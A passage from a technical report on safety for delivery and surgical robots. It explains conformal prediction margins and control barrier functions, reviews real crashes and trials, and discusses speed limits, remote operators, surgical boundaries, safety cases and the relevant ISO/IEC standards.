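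k = (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95

which is the 95th smallest. If this error is 0.5 metres, the robot subtracts 0.5 metres from every distance it measures from then on. When k is not a whole number, the engineers round it up.

The rule works because a new error is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the 99 old ones, and 95 of those positions are at or below the chosen error. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the general result that the next error has a k/(N + 1) chance of being no larger than the k-th smallest of N past errors.

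This proof assumes that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning any order is equally likely. In practice, the new cases must resemble the calibration cases. If the engineers measured all 99 errors on dry afternoons, the proof does not apply to errors on a wet night.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all conditions. If nine encounters in ten happen by day, a margin that is large enough 99% of the time by day and 59% at night still reaches 95% overall. The true rate also depends on the particular set of calibration data, and with 99 errors it will typically be a couple of percentage points above or below 95%.

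Engineers need at least 19 measured errors to set a margin for a 95% target and at least 999 for a 99.9% target. With these minimum numbers, the margin equals the largest error they have measured. A company that wanted a margin to fail less than once in a million encounters would need about a million errors measured in comparable conditions.

#### A walking robot among chairs

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) tested the method on a four-legged robot that had to cross a room without hitting chairs. The robot's detector drew a box around each chair, and the researchers used conformal prediction to decide how much to enlarge the boxes.

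If the robot becomes more cautious, it takes a different route and sees the chairs from new angles. Its errors may then no longer resemble those in the calibration data, which would violate the assumption of exchangeability. To address this, the researchers simulated 400 rooms and checked the detector from 2,000 positions in each. For each room, they recorded only the worst error, which was the smallest enlargement that would have covered all the visible chairs from every position. The margin then holds for any of those positions the robot passes through.

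For a target of 85%, the method moved each side of each box outwards by 0.73 metres. The robot then walked through 30 real arrangements of four to eight chairs and avoided a collision in 27 of them (90%). A version that averaged the errors over positions, instead of taking the worst, produced a margin of only 0.02 metres, and the robot hit a chair in half of its trials. Both versions used the same route planner, so this comparison is strong evidence for the larger margin.

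The trial is weaker evidence for the 85% guarantee, because 27 successes in 30 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%. An 85% target is also far too low for a public pavement, since it would allow a collision in 15 of every 100 rooms.

With a margin of 0.73 metres, the enlarged boxes left the robot about 0.4 metres of space on the narrowest paths in the trial, which were about 1.8 metres wide. The software recovered some of the lost space by combining views. If one view shows that part of an enlarged box is empty, the software removes that part from the map. This works for chairs because they stay where they are, but Dixit and colleagues list the assumption that obstacles don't move as a limitation.

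#### People and instruments that move

For a moving obstacle, the safety margin has to cover errors in its predicted path as well as its measured position. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) describes a planner for a robot that balances on a ball. The planner predicts each obstacle's path and uses conformal prediction to calculate a separate margin for each future time step. The prediction error grows as the planner looks further ahead, because a person may turn or change speed.

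*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applies a similar method to robot arms that work near people. In a simulation with recorded human movements, the typical space the robot had to avoid was 7.6 times smaller than under an existing industrial standard. Conformal margins kept the estimated chance of a dangerous failure below one in a million per hour, while margins based on a bell-shaped distribution of errors did not. The low estimate depends on how well the recordings represent people in a real workplace.

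Surgical research is at an earlier stage. *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025) uses conformal prediction to put error ranges around predictions of where an instrument will move next. Its authors believe this is the first use of the method in surgical guidance. A display could use these ranges to show a region of possible positions instead of a single, misleadingly precise point.

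### Control barrier functions

A margin protects people only if the robot's movements stay within the limits it sets. A control barrier function, a rule that limits movement near danger, can enforce this. Engineers define a quantity, h, that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the danger zone. The controller may choose any movement that doesn't reduce h faster than a permitted rate, which falls as h approaches zero.

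For a robot driving straight towards a stationary obstacle, h can be the distance that remains after subtracting the error margin and the required gap:

h = d̂ − ε − d_min

Here d̂ is the measured distance, ε the error margin and d_min the gap that the robot must keep. The rule then becomes a speed limit:

v ≤ α(d̂ − ε − d_min)

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may close the remaining distance. With α = 1/s, a measured distance of 3 metres, an error margin of 0.5 metres and a required gap of 0.5 metres, the limit is

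1 × (3 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 2 m/s

At a measured distance of 2 metres the limit is 1 m/s, and at 1 metre it is zero. The robot slows smoothly and never enters the 1-metre gap, provided that it can brake hard enough to stay within the limit as it falls. At 2 m/s this takes a deceleration of 2 m/s², as in the earlier stopping example. Doubling α would raise the limit from 2 m/s to 4 m/s at the same distance but would require four times the braking. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s, the robot has to subtract their speed from the limit, which reduces a limit of 2 m/s to 0.6 m/s.

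An error slightly larger than the margin reduces the safety gap but need not cause a collision. If the robot overestimates every distance by 0.8 metres instead of 0.5, it stops 0.2 metres from the obstacle instead of 0.5.

When a robot misses an obstacle, there is no distance to put into the formula, so the software either applies no speed limit or uses the sensor's maximum range. With a range of 10 metres, the rule would allow 9 m/s, far above a pavement robot's top speed. A robot that doesn't detect a pane of glass can therefore drive into it at full speed without breaking the rule.

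The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explicitly assumes accurate perception of everything within range in its proof, which covers collisions with obstacles in the controller's list. When the list of moving obstacles is empty, the controller applies no barrier for them.

The classical method assumes that the robot knows h everywhere. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) adapts the method to a limited sensing range and tests it in numerical examples. A robot can also treat space it hasn't yet observed as occupied, which stops it from rushing around a blind corner. Neither change helps with glass if the sensors report the space behind the pane as clear.

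#### A robot dog and a line of cones

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) includes missed detections in its mathematics. The robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, used a model that processes images and text to recognise hazards that an ordinary obstacle detector would ignore. For example, a line of traffic cones closes off an area even though the robot could fit between them. A control barrier function then kept the robot out of the area.

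In their proof, the researchers assigned a probability to detecting a hazard at each distance. Because a model that misses a hazard in one image often misses it in the next, they set aside a third of the permitted risk for situations in which the model keeps failing, and used cautious detection rates for all other situations. Under these assumptions, they calculated that at least 90% of journeys would be safe.

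The robot avoided the hazard in 28 of 30 dangerous tasks in simulation and in 13 of 15 (87%) in physical trials. The physical result is slightly below the calculated 90%, but 15 trials are too few to show that the calculation was wrong. The physical robot also completed 13 of 15 safe tasks, which tested whether the system would interfere with harmless journeys.

Of the four failures on the physical robot, one occurred because the model set an overly cautious rule that blocked a safe route. The other three involved hazards that the software had misidentified or put in the wrong place. None came from the barrier function. The model is also slow. In a separate test on a powerful graphics processor, it took an average of 4.1 seconds per image, and a pavement robot at 6.4 km/h would travel 7.3 metres in that time.

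#### Boundaries in surgery

In surgery, a barrier function can keep an instrument inside a permitted region or outside a forbidden one. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) simulates a flexible robot that cuts around tumours in the digestive tract. The researchers deliberately put some points of the planned path too close to a tumour, and the barrier function kept the blade out of the protected area each time. The simulation gave the robot the exact size and position of every tumour. In a patient, software would have to estimate these from camera images, and a 2 mm error in a tumour's estimated position would shift the protected area by 2 mm.

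Empleo and colleagues used an egg-shaped boundary to stop their stitching robot from pulling the needle out through the tissue. They tested it on a recorded needle path because their simulator could not run the necessary speed controller more than once a second. The test showed that the boundary formula changes an unsafe command as intended, but not whether a real instrument, with slack in its cables, would follow the corrected command closely enough.

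### What the researchers proved and what they measured

| Work | Proved | Main assumption | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A limit on false alarms for each camera view | New successful runs resemble the calibration runs | 2.5% false alarms and 95.6% of failures detected, in simulation and on a physical robot |
| Dixit and colleagues | No collision in at least 85% of rooms | New rooms resemble the calibration rooms, and obstacles stay still | No collision in 27 of 30 real rooms |
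| Ravichandran and colleagues | At least 90% of journeys safe | The assumed detection rates are right | Hazard avoided in 13 of 15 dangerous tasks on a physical robot |
| Empleo and colleagues | The needle stays inside a boundary | The robot follows speed commands quickly enough | The boundary held on a recorded path from a simulator |

The guarantee from Huang and colleagues limits how often the monitor raises false alarms but not how many failures it misses, because they calibrated it only on successful runs. The limit applies to runs similar to those. They measured the 95.6% detection rate on the failures they tested, and the rate could be very different for a new kind of failure.

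A company using Dixit and colleagues' method would have to collect new calibration errors after changing a camera, updating the detector or moving its robots to another city, because each change can make the old errors unrepresentative.

The assumptions about detection are the hardest to check because the relevant failures are rare. Possenti and colleagues partly address this with a free set of 94 programs that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity. Each altered image or scan is labeled with its fault. A delivery company could run the programs on its own recordings to measure how many faults its monitor detects, how quickly it detects them and how often it raises an alarm on unaltered data. Recordings can't show how the robot would have moved after an alarm, so the company would have to repeat the most serious cases with a physical robot on a closed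 track.

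## Speed limits, boundaries, human supervision and safety standards

Runtime monitors and safety margins can't catch every perception error, so companies, cities and hospitals also use measures to limit the harm from missed errors. They slow robots down, keep them out of some places, stop surgical tools at a boundary and let a person intervene. The physics behind most of these measures is simple, but there is much less evidence that they prevent injuries.

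### Changes after the crashes in Chicago and Tallinn

After its crash, Serve lowered its robots' speed near every bus shelter on the map. This measure depends on the map and the robot's estimate of its own position being accurate, and it doesn't cover glass shop doors or new shelters that haven't been mapped yet.

Lower speeds may not stop delivery robots from breaking glass. Coco's robots have a top speed of about 5 mph (8 km/h), according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*, and one of them still broke a bus shelter. At half that speed, it would have had a quarter of the kinetic energy, which would have been safer for anyone sitting behind the glass. Sharp turns may matter as much as speed. Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* describes videos in which the Serve robot was almost halfway past the shelter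 when it suddenly veered towards the glass.

After its crash, Coco gave its remote operators more training and a rule against driving through bus shelters. The rule covers every shelter in any light, but it works only when a person is steering, recognises the shelter and remembers the rule. A no-entry zone on the robot's map would not depend on anyone's memory. A broader rule would have operators keep the robot where pedestrians already walk, because glass doesn't block that part of the pavement.

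Starship changed its delivery route to avoid the Tallinn junction during its investigation, according to *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП*. The new route avoids only that junction. Others may also have a lit advertisement that lines up with the signals from a robot's viewpoint, and only the planned software changes could prevent errors there. Starship has not described those changes in enough detail for an outsider to judge them. The company also said after the 2017 collision in Tallinn that the incident would help it improve its software, Delfi reported.

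A self-driving car in Tartu, Estonia, has a safeguard against this kind of error. According to the University of Tartu, the car gets the state of each traffic light from the city's control system over the internet and uses its camera if the connection fails. The university says the network has often been more reliable than the camera. A pavement robot could go further and cross only when both sources indicate green. A billboard can't alter the network data, but the robot would still have to match each message to the right light, and the city would have to share data for its pedestrian signals.

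Crash counts will take a long time to show whether any of these changes worked. Coco said its crash was the first of its kind in more than a million miles. Its robots would need to travel about three million miles without another such crash to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen below one per million miles, by the same calculation as for the Tallinn junction. Tests with real shelters and traffic lights would give an answer sooner.

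### Speed, weight and routes

Several US cities and counties have adopted or drafted speed limits for pavement robots. The stopping distances in the table are based on the same half-second delay and braking of 2 m/s² as in the earlier example.

| Place | Limit | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| San José, draft | 8 km/h on pavements and crossings | 2.3 m |
| Miami-Dade County, draft | 9.6 km/h in busy pedestrian areas | 3.1 m |
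| Coral Gables | 11 km/h | 3.9 m |
| Miami Beach, and the Miami-Dade draft for other pavements | 12.8 km/h | 4.9 m |
| Miami-Dade County, draft | 16 km/h on crossings, after a full stop | 7.2 m |

The San José figure comes from World Journal's *聖荷西提新草案 規管送餐機器人*, and the Miami Beach limit comes from La Nación's *Permisos de US$100 y seguros*. Infobae's *Coral Gables aprueba nuevas reglas para robots de delivery* (2026) reports the Coral Gables limit. Infobae's *Miami-Dade busca regular los robots de reparto con límites de velocidad* (2026) reports that the Miami-Dade commissioners were due to vote on their draft on 17 November 2026.

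None of these limits would slow a Starship robot, which travels at about 6.4 km/h, or noticeably slow one of Coco's. They mainly restrict faster robots that companies may want to introduce later. The limits are also high given the results of the Swiss crash tests, in which a child's estimated risk of a serious chest injury rose about thirtyfold between 5.4 and 11 km/h. The Coral Gables limit is at the upper end of that range.

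Miami-Dade's higher speed limit applies on crossings, where speed is most useful, but it saves little time. Starting from rest and accelerating at 2 m/s², a robot crosses a seven-metre road in about 2.7 seconds with a top speed of 16 km/h and about 2.9 seconds with a top speed of 12.8 km/h. The higher limit saves less than a fifth of a second and adds more than two metres to the stopping distance, which matters to pedestrians on the same crossing. It would save more time on a wider road.

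San José is also considering much faster robots. World Journal reports that DoorDash's robot Dot is about 1.5 metres tall and built to travel at up to 32 km/h in cycle lanes. Even braking at 5 m/s², a robot at that speed needs about 12 metres to stop, so it has to detect a cyclist or a fallen rider much sooner than a pavement robot does.

Weight limits matter mainly when a robot pins someone against a wall, because extra mass adds little to the impact when the person is free to move. A lighter robot is also easier for a passer-by to lift off a kerb ramp.

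A bumper with a contact switch detects an obstacle that the cameras have missed, but at normal speed it does so too late to avoid a hard blow. If it can compress by 5 cm and the robot brakes at 2 m/s² from the first touch, the robot can stop within those 5 cm only from a speed of

v = √(2 × 2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.45 m/s

or 1.6 km/h. At higher speeds the bumper softens the collision and tells the robot that it has hit something. That signal is valuable because it doesn't depend on the sensors that failed.

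Cities can also close routes. La Nación reports that Miami Beach bans robots from the Beachwalk and the Baywalk, two of its busiest walkways, and requires each robot to have lights and a flag and to make a periodic sound. These help people notice the robot, which the drivers and cyclists observed in San José often failed to do. The Miami-Dade draft would keep robots off the streets during the hours when school speed limits apply. But closing a route protects people only from the dangers the city anticipated. Florida law also prevents Coral Gables from banning the robots or capping their number.

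### Where a robot should stop

A robot whose perception is no longer reliable needs a fallback state, the safest condition it can still reach. On a wide pavement, this usually means stopping, which leaves an obstacle that pedestrians can walk around.

A robot that stops on a pavement can still harm people who can't get around it. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites interviews by Bennett and colleagues about real incidents, including one in which a robot stopped in a place that was safe for itself but blocked a kerb ramp, keeping a wheelchair user from getting off the road. In Chicago, a group of Coco robots clogged a pavement after they all changed route at the same time, which the company attributed to a deployment error, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

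Florida's local rules address part of this problem. The Miami-Dade draft forbids robots to obstruct kerb ramps, crossings and bus stops. Like the rules in Coral Gables and Miami Beach, it also limits robots to 30 minutes of idling when they are not making deliveries. That limit alone would do little to help someone waiting in the road because a robot is blocking the ramp. A robot that has to stop should therefore first move past the ramp if it can do so safely, which requires a map of the ramps.

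Stopping on a crossing can be the most dangerous choice. A robot travelling at 6.4 km/h in the middle of a seven-metre road can reach either kerb in about two seconds. If it stops and waits 20 seconds for a remote operator to take over, it spends ten times as long in the path of traffic. Continuing forward is usually better than reversing, because the robot has been observing the space ahead and may see less behind it. If something blocks the way forward, the robot may have no good option.

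The robot should therefore check its sensors at the kerb and set off only if it could still reach the other side after losing one of them. Traffic rules can allow a robot to finish a crossing it has started. *RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots in city streets, counts entering a crossing without a walk signal as a violation, but lets a robot that entered on a walk signal finish crossing after the signal changes. The benchmark takes its rules partly from Washington State, which generally restricts delivery robots to pavements and crossings and requires them to obey pedestrian signals.

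### What a robot should do after contact

Delivery robots have behaved differently after collisions. Popular Science reported that the Serve robot in West Town stood still for a few moments and then backed up, and that other videos show it driving away with glass falling off its lid. Rus.Postimees reported that the robot that hit a Tallinn bus in 2020 continued its trip after a patrol from the bus company had recorded the damage. In Arizona, a robot reversed towards the woman it had knocked down.

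After any contact, a delivery robot shouldn't rely only on its own perception to decide its next movement, because that perception may have been wrong. It should stop, stay still and connect to a human operator, who checks every camera for someone beside, behind or under it. If the robot is in a traffic lane and nobody is near it, the operator can move it to the kerb. If someone is lying next to it, it should stay where it is and warn approaching traffic while the operator calls for help.

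According to Starship, the Tallinn robot did much of this in 2026. The weak point was the office team's conclusion that the situation was clear. Operators would do better to assume that any collision with a bus may have injured someone, and to call the bus company.

A robot also needs an inspection after a collision before it resumes work. A knock that turns a camera by a few degrees can shift everything the software reports, and the robot may not detect the change. The Philadelphia robot that drove on with a damaged wheel could have had other faults too. Recordings from just before the impact also need to be saved, because later data may overwrite them. Miami-Dade's draft would require operators to report any injury or property damage within 24 hours, soon enough for an inspector to request the recordings.

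### Boundaries for surgical tools

A virtual fixture is a software boundary that resists or stops a surgical tool when it leaves a permitted region. Some fixtures guide the tool along a planned line, as a ruler guides a pencil. Others surround a nerve or an artery and keep the tool out.

A boundary can be soft or hard. At a soft boundary, the robot pushes back like a spring. If the resistance grows by 2 newtons for every millimetre and the surgeon presses with 6 newtons, the tool goes 3 mm past the line. At a hard boundary, the robot cuts the power to the drill or locks the arm. A hard boundary protects better against a slip of the hand but is harder to override when the surgeon has a good reason to continue.

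Researchers tested hard boundaries in a simulated operation on the mastoid, the bone behind the ear, where surgeons drill close to the facial nerve and the inner ear. Seven experienced surgeons drilled with and without a system that stopped the instrument near such structures. With the system, they got better results and showed less physical strain, but took longer. A simulation with seven surgeons is limited evidence about the effects on patients. Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017) reviewed studies of surgical guidance and concluded that systems that only inform the surgeon should be judged separately from systems that intervene, for example by disabling the instrument. Those that only inform improved patient safety and helped surgeons identify anatomy.

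#### The boundary moves with the registration

The software draws the boundary on the scan and uses the registration to place it in the patient, so any registration error misplaces the boundary by the same amount. *Errors according to the number of registered markers used in navigation-assisted surgery* calls registration errors the most significant errors in image-guided surgery.

Suppose the software stops a drill 2 mm from a nerve. The registration is off by 1.3 mm, the typical error in the earlier example, and the drill is that much closer to the nerve than the software calculates. The drill advances at 5 mm a second and takes a tenth of a second to stop, which uses up another 0.5 mm. The real gap is

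2 − 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.2 mm

If the system places the drill 2 mm farther from the nerve than it really is, the drill enters the nerve by 0.5 mm, even though the software has followed its rule exactly. If the error is in the opposite direction, the drill stops too early and the surgeon can't remove diseased bone well clear of the nerve. Surgeons who encounter these false stops may switch the boundary off.

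The engineer could widen the margin to 4 mm, but a surgeon may need to work within 2 mm of the nerve. In that case, only better registration can make the boundary both safe and usable. A surgeon who trusts the boundary may also drill faster near it than they would by hand, in which case the registration error does more damage than it would without the boundary.

### Checks that don't depend on the same data

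A check protects the patient best if it can show when the navigation display is wrong. Repeating the registration with the same reference points can reveal a careless touch with the pointer, but if a reference point has moved since the scan, every repetition contains the same error.

*Surgical Navigation, Augmented Reality, and 3D Printing* shows how two kinds of accuracy check differed in one patient, whose surgeons removed a tumour from the hard palate. They used screws as reference points and registered the scan three times, with fit errors of 0.77, 0.93 and 0.81 mm. The team later compared the edges of the cut recorded by the navigation system with a new CT scan. The average distance was about 1 mm, and 90% of the points were within 2 mm. Nobody could have known from the fit errors, all below 1 mm, that the other 10% of points were at least 2 mm off.

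The errors were larger towards the back of the palate than at the front. On the left side, a cutting guide that was still in place seems to have limited the pointer's movement, so some of the measured distance came from the check itself. The CT scan measured the accuracy of the guidance, but it came after the operation, so it couldn't have prevented a wrong cut.

Before every critical step, a surgeon can take a few seconds to touch a known landmark and check that the display shows the correct position. This can prevent a wrong cut, but it checks only a small area. Hospitals can combine it with a new scan before the surgeon closes the wound. The landmark should be one that the team did not use for registration, because the display tends to look right at registration points even if it is wrong elsewhere.

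### Remote operators

Cities increasingly ask for human monitoring of delivery robots. Infobae's *Miami Beach impone restricciones a los robots de delivery* (2026) reports that companies in Miami Beach must show they have uninterrupted monitoring. The Miami-Dade draft would require real-time supervision. CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* reported that Chicago alderman Walter Burnett stressed the importance of "consistent monitoring" after the crash.

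Starship rejects constant monitoring as physically impossible and economically unsustainable. The economic objection is easier to believe. If one person watched ten robots, a fleet of 2,700 would need 270 people at a time, or 810 for three shifts a day. A company could hire that many people, but their wages would make every delivery more expensive. A Florida city may also mean something less demanding by constant monitoring, such as software that alerts a person as soon as a robot reports a problem.

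Such alerts don't help when a robot makes a mistake with high confidence. The Tallinn robot treated a red signal as permission to cross, so there was no obvious trigger for an alert. Only someone already watching could have stopped it, and they would have had to read the signal correctly through the robot's camera.

#### The number of robots per person

Suppose an operator is responsible for 20 robots, each of which needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. When one robot calls, the chance that at least one of the other 19 already needs help is

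1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17%

If each robot needs help 5% of the time, for instance on an icy evening, the chance is 62%. The calls are also unlikely to be independent, because snow, a network failure or a faulty update can affect the whole fleet, as happened on a small scale with the group of Coco robots in Chicago. A company that staffs for an average day will have too few operators when its robots are most likely to make mistakes. A robot in the road, unlike one waiting at a kerb, can't safely queue for an operator.

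#### Video delay

A remote operator sees the street with a delay. If the video and the return command together take half a second and the operator needs one second to react, a robot at 8 km/h travels 3.3 metres before it begins to brake. It then needs another 1.2 metres to stop, for a total of about 4.6 metres, almost twice the distance in the earlier example with software in control. These delays are assumptions, and a real connection may be faster or slower. With such delays, an operator can still choose a route or free a stuck robot, but the robot's own software has to respond to a child who steps out two metres ahead.

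People also make mistakes, as when a remotely driven taxi crashed in Tallinn. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* reports that other traffic hid the taxi from the vehicle it collided with. Estonian law treats the remote operator as the driver, and regulators require a safety driver inside each taxi. If the company followed that rule, two people were in a position to prevent the crash.

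*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people who monitor highly reliable systems are more likely to become complacent. In one experiment it cites, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. At the Tallinn junction, an operator would have watched about 4,000 uneventful passages before the incident.

Serve and Coco both use remote operators to monitor and help their robots. These operators are useful even if they miss some errors, because they can recognise that a robot is stuck on a ramp, speak to someone who is hurt or take a damaged robot out of service. People are good at these tasks, and a few seconds' delay does little harm. They are worse at watching constantly for rare, sudden mistakes, so city rules that rely on this are likely to work less well than intended.

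### Surgeons and their guidance

Surgeons supervise from much closer, and experiments have measured how guidance affects what they notice. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes four of these experiments. In two, Dixon and colleagues asked ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope through a model of the nose and sinuses that contained a loose screw and a displaced optic nerve. In the third, Marcus and colleagues placed a surgical clip in a model head. In the fourth, Hughes-Hallett and colleagues showed participants a video with a forgotten swab and a stitch in view.

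| Experiment | What participants should have noticed | With an overlay | Without an overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, first | Screw or displaced nerve | 1 of 15 | 12 of 17 |
| Dixon and colleagues, second | Screw | 8 of 25 | 15 of 25, with guidance on a separate screen |
| Marcus and colleagues | Surgical clip | 10 of 30, over three types of overlay | 9 of 10 |
| Hughes-Hallett and colleagues | Swab | 12 of 49, over two types of overlay | 7 of 24 |

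In the first experiment, the overlay also helped people steer more accurately, but it seems to have drawn their attention away from everything else. In Marcus and colleagues' trial, only four of the ten people who used the separate screen noticed the clip, no better than with most of the overlays. The participants in that trial were students and junior doctors without endoscopic experience, so the result may not hold for specialists.

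Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found no substantial effect of the overlay. They suggest that people in the earlier trials had more to do because they had to keep the tracked instruments in the camera's view. Their own results fit this explanation, as 3 of the 39 participants who had to count instrument movements noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who only watched. A hospital that introduces guidance could therefore have someone other than the surgeon manage the equipment.

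These trials tested whether people overlook something unexpected beside correct guidance. People can also trust wrong guidance too much, and the clearest figures on this come from doctors who read scans. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a high error rate for a product on sale. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A surgeon can also feel and see the tissue, so the size of the effect may differ in the operating theatre.

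Users can notice an error in a display and still prefer that display. In *The value of Augmented Reality in surgery*, participants tried two kinds of guidance for keyhole liver surgery, one of which was an overlay. The overlay was visibly misaligned from some camera positions, even though nothing in the test setup could deform. Most participants still preferred it, and three engineers who liked the other display's less cluttered design felt more confident with the overlay.

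#### The case for relying on the surgeon

Guidance can improve results for patients despite these weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* describes RIDERS, a randomised trial of 136 patients. Cancer cells remained at the edge of the tissue next to the preserved nerves and blood vessels in fewer cases when surgeons used an AI-generated overlay than when they relied on their memory of an MRI scan. Only 82 patients reached the 12-month follow-up, so it is too early to know whether fewer cancers came back.

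*Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that a surgeon at a robot's console can't see the patient, the robot and the team clearly, and that collisions between robotic arms, the assistant's arm and the patient are common. Other staff can make up for the surgeon's limited view if they stay alert and speak up. But a robot that lets the surgeon control more instruments leaves the team at the bedside with less to do, and they may lose concentration. A hospital can counter this by giving a named person a specific task, such as reading out the position on the display while the surgeon touches a landmark.

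### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that someone can test. For a pavement robot, one branch might look like this:

- Claim: the robot doesn't enter a crossing on a red signal.
- Argument: it sets off only if its camera and the city's signal data both indicate green.
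- Evidence: results from several thousand trials, including trials at night with a lit advertisement behind the signal.
- Assumption: the map links each crossing to the right signal.

The format makes gaps easier to find. A reviewer can ask what happens when the network is down, or whether anyone has checked the map since the last roadworks. An incident like the one in Tallinn contradicts a claim, so the company has to find the argument or assumption that failed and look for other places where it fails.

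Companies usually write their own safety cases, and people who want to launch a product tend to look for evidence in its favour. A weak assumption can also go unnoticed in a long document. An outside reviewer with access to the logs can partly remedy these problems.

### What the main standards require

Four standards cover different parts of the problem.

| Standard | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
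| ISO 13482 | 2014; ISO has been preparing a broader revision for service robots | Safety of personal care robots |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Road vehicles that are dangerous without any component being faulty |
| ISO 14971 | 2019 | Risk management for medical devices |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | 2019, with an amendment in 2023 | Basic safety and essential performance of robotic surgical equipment |

ISO 13482 requires manufacturers to identify hazards, reduce them through design, add protective devices and warn users about any remaining hazards. Its list of hazards includes wrong autonomous decisions. The 2014 edition was written for robots that serve, carry or physically assist people, so it fits only loosely with delivery robots that move among strangers on a pavement.

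A risk assessment depends on the judgment of the people who make it, so a company can fill in every row and still misjudge which danger matters most. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) includes a risk assessment for a mobile robot on a work site. It lists sensible remedies, such as a lower speed where the robot might touch a worker and an emergency stop button in case it fails to halt. But it rates electrocution and a breakdown caused by dust as equally severe.

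ISO 21448 is the standard most relevant to perception errors. It covers systems that are dangerous even when every part works as designed, because the sensors or software can't handle a situation or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, test them, and try to reduce both known and undiscovered dangerous situations. The combination of conditions that Starship blamed in Tallinn would be one such trigger.

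*Risk Management Core* (2023) describes a self-driving car specified to stop at a crossing when a pedestrian wants to use it. If a pedestrian walks across the road between the car and the crossing, the specified behaviour is still to stop at the crossing, beyond the pedestrian. The car can therefore hit someone even when no part is broken and it has not misread any object. The standard covers road vehicles, so a pavement robot company would have to adopt its method voluntarily.

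Makers of medical devices use ISO 14971 to estimate how likely and how severe each possible harm is, to reduce the risk and to keep checking it with information from devices in use. A safer design takes priority over a protective device, and both take priority over a warning. The laminated label that the maker of ROSA Brain sent to hospitals in 2021 was a warning, the weakest of the three, although it was a stopgap until a software update. ISO 14971 doesn't set an acceptable number of injuries or registration error, so the maker has to justify its own limits.

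IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for surgical robots to the general standard for electrical medical equipment. These requirements apply to equipment that moves or places instruments mechanically. A navigation system that only shows a position, such as TruDi, would therefore not be covered, even if showing the wrong position can do as much damage as a wrong movement.

None of the four standards is a law, but regulators give them indirect legal effect. The FDA recognises certain standards, including ISO 14971, and accepts a maker's declaration that it has followed them as part of the evidence for a device. In the European Union, a maker that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A maker can usually use another method if it can show that the result is as safe.

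### Updates to learned software

Rules for changing existing products matter as much as rules for new ones. The Pendleton drones crashed because of wrong altitude readings after a software update, and an update to ROSA Brain either introduced a second positioning fault or failed to fix it.

In the United States, a company that changes a cleared medical device has to decide whether the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If so, it needs a new clearance before selling the changed version. This is awkward for machine-learning software, which a company may want to retrain often, so US law also allows a predetermined change control plan. The company describes in advance what it intends to change, how it will test each new version and what could go wrong, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make those changes without a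 new application, but any change outside the plan goes through the ordinary process.

The plan works only if its tests can detect the ways an update could make the program worse. A maker might promise that a retrained program will label arteries at least as accurately as the old one on a fixed set of scans. A new version could pass with higher average accuracy and still do worse on patients with unusual anatomy. It could also slow down the display, which a test on stored scans would not detect.

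The local rules for pavement robots in Florida cover permits, insurance, speed and behaviour, but press accounts of them mention no duty to report a software update. A robot's behaviour may therefore change after the city grants its permit, without the city being told. A city could ask companies to report changes that affect crossings or speed, along with the results of a fixed set of tests.

Liability gives companies another reason to test their updates. The Spanish technology site Xataka reports that a new EU directive treats software and AI as products, so injured people can claim for defects in them. The directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026, and robots already on the streets remain under rules from 1985. Estonian law treats the holder of a delivery robot as a driver, so the delivery platform or the manufacturer may be responsible for a crash, depending on which owns the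 robot.

### Whether compliance reduces injuries

No published comparison seems to show that delivery or surgical robots built to these standards injure fewer people than similar robots built without them. Such a comparison would be hard to make because nearly every surgical robot on the market has gone through some risk management, which leaves no group without it to compare against, and because companies that follow a voluntary standard may also be more careful in other ways.

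Complying with regulations doesn't guarantee that a robot is safe. ROSA Brain was a regulated device, and its maker still had to recall it twice for positioning faults. The recalls don't show that the rules were useless, because regulation also led to them, and nobody can count the faults that engineers removed before the robot went on sale.

Local speed limits and reporting duties would be easier to evaluate, because neighbouring cities have introduced them at different times and in different forms. Researchers could compare injuries, near misses and blocked ramps before and after each rule took effect, in cities with and without it. They would need to know how far the robots travelled in each city and how many crossings they made. Under Miami-Dade's draft, operators would report incidents within 24 hours. Adding the distance and the number of crossings to the annual permit would cost the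 companies very little.
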